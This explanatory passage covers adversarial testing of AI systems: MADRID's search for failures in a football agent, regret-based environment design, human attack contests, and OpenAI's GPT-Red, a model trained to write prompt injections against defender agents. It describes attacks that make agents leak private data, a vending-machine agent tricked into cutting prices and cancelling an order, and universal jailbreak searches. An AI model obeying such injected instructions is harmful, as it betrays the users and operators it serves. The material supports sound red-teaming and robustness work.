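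A large difference suggests that TiZero could have done better, since another program did. MADRID needs a simulator that can start from any position, but it doesn't need access to TiZero's weights.

From random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the comparison programs, so random testing would not have revealed a problem. Yet in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker program did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, and in one case a slow-moving attacker got past three of them and scored.

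The measured differences are probably somewhat too large, because four games is a small sample and a search that keeps the largest of many noisy averages will favour lucky results. Replaying the stored positions would correct for this. A real opponent can't choose where everyone stands at the start, but any opponent can slow down, so the weakness against opponents who slow down looks the easiest to exploit.

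MADRID will miss mistakes that all the programs share, because the difference between their results is zero. This could happen often, since 48 of the 51 programs are earlier versions of the target. The choice of categories can also hide failures, because two unrelated mistakes with the ball in the same cell fall into the same slot, and only one is kept.

Samvelyan also adapted the method to language models. This version, called Rainbow Teaming, varies prompts instead of football positions and has helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

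### Designing environments that are hard but possible

In environment design, a program controls features such as the walls of a maze or the bends of a racetrack. Researchers usually use the method to train an agent as well as test it, so it requires an adjustable simulator and an agent that can practise there many times.

Placing walls at random rarely produces a demanding maze. Looking for the maze where the agent earns least has the opposite problem, because the worst maze is one with no way out. Regret avoids both problems. Write U(π, θ) for the average return, or total reward, that policy π earns in environment θ. The regret of π in that environment is

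R(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

which is the best achievable return minus the agent's return. For the learners in the auction and the two-squares task, regret meant the loss compared with always choosing the best single option. Here the comparison is with the best policy for each environment. MADRID's differences are estimates of this quantity, and on average they can't exceed it.

| Environment | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
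|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Winding maze | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sealed maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for the lowest return would choose the sealed maze, where regret is zero because no policy could do better. A search for the highest regret chooses the winding maze, where the agent could earn 0.6 more. Regret also falls to zero in any environment the agent masters, so the search moves on to other environments as the agent improves.

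#### PAIRED

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach with a method called PAIRED. The best achievable return is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the protagonist, which is the agent it is meant to improve. A third network designs the environments. The designer and the antagonist receive more reward when the antagonist outscores the protagonist, and the protagonist learns to close the gap.

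They also prove a guarantee for tasks with clear success and failure. Suppose that successes earn between 0.9 and 1, failures earn between 0 and 0.05, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Such a policy's regret never exceeds 0.1, whereas a policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least 0.85 there. Minimising the highest regret therefore selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

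In practice, the accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If the antagonist earned 0.95 in the open room but only 0.2 in the winding maze, the estimated regrets would be 0.05 and zero, and the designer would build open rooms. Luck can also distort the estimate. PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return over several tries, so two equally good agents would appear to differ in a game of chance.

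*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes other problems with PAIRED. In the paper's maze task, the designer must set more than 169 values before it gets any feedback, and it often settles on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing task, the designer found tracks that the antagonist could drive but the protagonist couldn't, and the protagonist never caught up. After five million training steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks. Rewarding variety and letting the protagonist copy the antagonist made PAIRED competitive with the best methods of the time.

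#### Regret that no agent can avoid

A search guided by regret can choose the wrong environments even when it measures regret perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with a goal at either the left or right end, where the agent can't see which. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1. An agent that guesses at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 in both versions of the maze, and no other rule has a lower worst-case regret.

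Suppose the other environments are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9. The agent's regret there is at most 0.9, which is lower than in the T-shaped mazes, so the designer keeps building T-shaped mazes even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them. Beukman and colleagues propose keeping the agent's behaviour in the T-shaped mazes unchanged once it can't improve there, and then searching the remaining environments. Using regret only for testing has a similar problem, because high regret may come from missing information instead of a bad rule.

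### Human contests

People can look for failures with no more access than an ordinary user has. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with over 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every case in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison favours the people, because a case counted as broken if any one of the hundreds of participants succeeded. Still, people can invent attacks unlike the examples a program starts from.

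Contests are expensive and hard to repeat under the same conditions. Participants also differ greatly in skill, so a contest may turn up few exploits only because the best attackers did not enter.

### GPT-Red

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained a language model to do much of this work. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and then trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models. Its opponents, the defenders, are language models that carry out ordinary tasks such as searching the web or handling email. A round of training works roughly as follows:

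1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may write, such as one email or one search result.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. It tries drafts on the defender, sees the results and revises.
3. Automatic checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider could not. An invalid attack earns nothing.
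4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

The defender has to finish its work, so it can't earn the full reward by refusing everything. As the defender improves, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In smaller experiments, defenders trained this way became robust faster and ended up more robust than those trained against attackers that did not learn.

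With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different strengths rewarded it for probing each one to find its particular weakness. This skill also helps against unfamiliar models, and GPT-Red could break models and systems it had not trained on. Individual attacks transferred less well. Some that an early version had found for one of nine defenders failed when the researchers tried them on the other eight. The researchers also say that attackers trained against unchanging defenders did worse on unfamiliar ones, but they published no figures for this.

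#### How well it attacks

OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT‑Red*, reports that the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios from an earlier contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model. This does not necessarily reverse the result from Nasr and colleagues, who counted a case as broken if anyone broke it, because Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

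GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

#### What it did for the defenders

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. The table includes direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules through their own message.

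| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share of cases in which it failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the contest scenarios | under 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% (GPT-5.1: 94.8%) |
| Attacks and tasks kept out of its training | 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |

Some of the failures in the last row are probably grading errors, since noise in the tests sometimes makes a perfect score impossible. OpenAI says that normal capabilities were unaffected and that it also tested for unnecessary refusals, but the announcement gives no figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether there was a small loss in performance like the one in robust image classifiers.

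The 0.05% figure is the least informative because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. KataGo also learned to beat the original cyclic adversary, but became vulnerable again after that adversary trained further. GPT-Red could revise its drafts against GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, but training it further against the finished model and measuring again would be a harder test.

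### What a failed search shows

If a system passes all n random tests, its failure rate is probably below about 3/n. This is because a system with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than one case in a thousand.

This applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. If one message in a billion breaks a model, a tester who tries 3,000 random messages has about three chances in a million of finding one, while an adversary who finds one can send it every time.

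No such formula applies to an adaptive search, because each attempt depends on the ones before. If the search finds nothing, the system may be robust, or the search may have been weak, too short or aimed at the wrong changes. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust.

When a search finds no exploit, that is stronger evidence of robustness if the same search has succeeded on similar systems. GPT-Red found working attacks on all the earlier GPT-5 models, so its difficulty with GPT-5.6 is better evidence than an untried program's failure would be. Testers could also plant a known weakness in a copy of the model and check whether the search finds it.

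### What stronger assurance would need

A developer who reports a failed search should say how much effort went into it. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks in connection with GPT-5.6. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with many requests it should refuse. The hours are measured in units of the A100, an older GPU that would need about 80 years to do the same work on its own.

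A total like this is hard to interpret by itself. Fixing the budget in advance would make results comparable between models and stop a developer from ending the search when the results look good. The budget also has to be large. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no real computational security if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

Testers should also keep some types of attack out of training. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks, tested it on the stronger half, and reserved agentic coding entirely for testing. The failure rates on these tests were much higher than the 0.05%, and are probably a better guide to how the model would do against new attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the earlier contest, but those were a fixed list written before the model existed. A stricter test would use new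 attacks from an independent team that knows the defence.

Proofs are possible when the set of allowed changes is small or simple. For the weighted-sum classifier of cats and trucks, changing each number by up to 8/255 can lower the score by at most about 1.93. A cat picture that scores 2.5 will therefore keep its label under any such change, and no search is necessary.

Testers can check how a planner handles every deletion of a single action. Deleting an action that the optimal plan doesn't use leaves that plan available, so only the actions in the plan matter. If the plan has 50 steps, the planner has to run 51 times, once to find the plan and once for each deletion. Checking combinations of deletions quickly becomes impractical, since three deletions require roughly 50³ = 125,000 runs. Vie and colleagues prove that finding the most harmful set of deletions is NP-hard, so probably no efficient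 method works for every case.

A proof doesn't apply to changes outside the set it covers, such as a rotated picture or a newly added action. For an agent that reads the web, nobody can usefully describe every text a stranger might write. Proofs are more likely to work for the software around the model. They could show, for example, that the software can send payments only to accounts in the user's own records.
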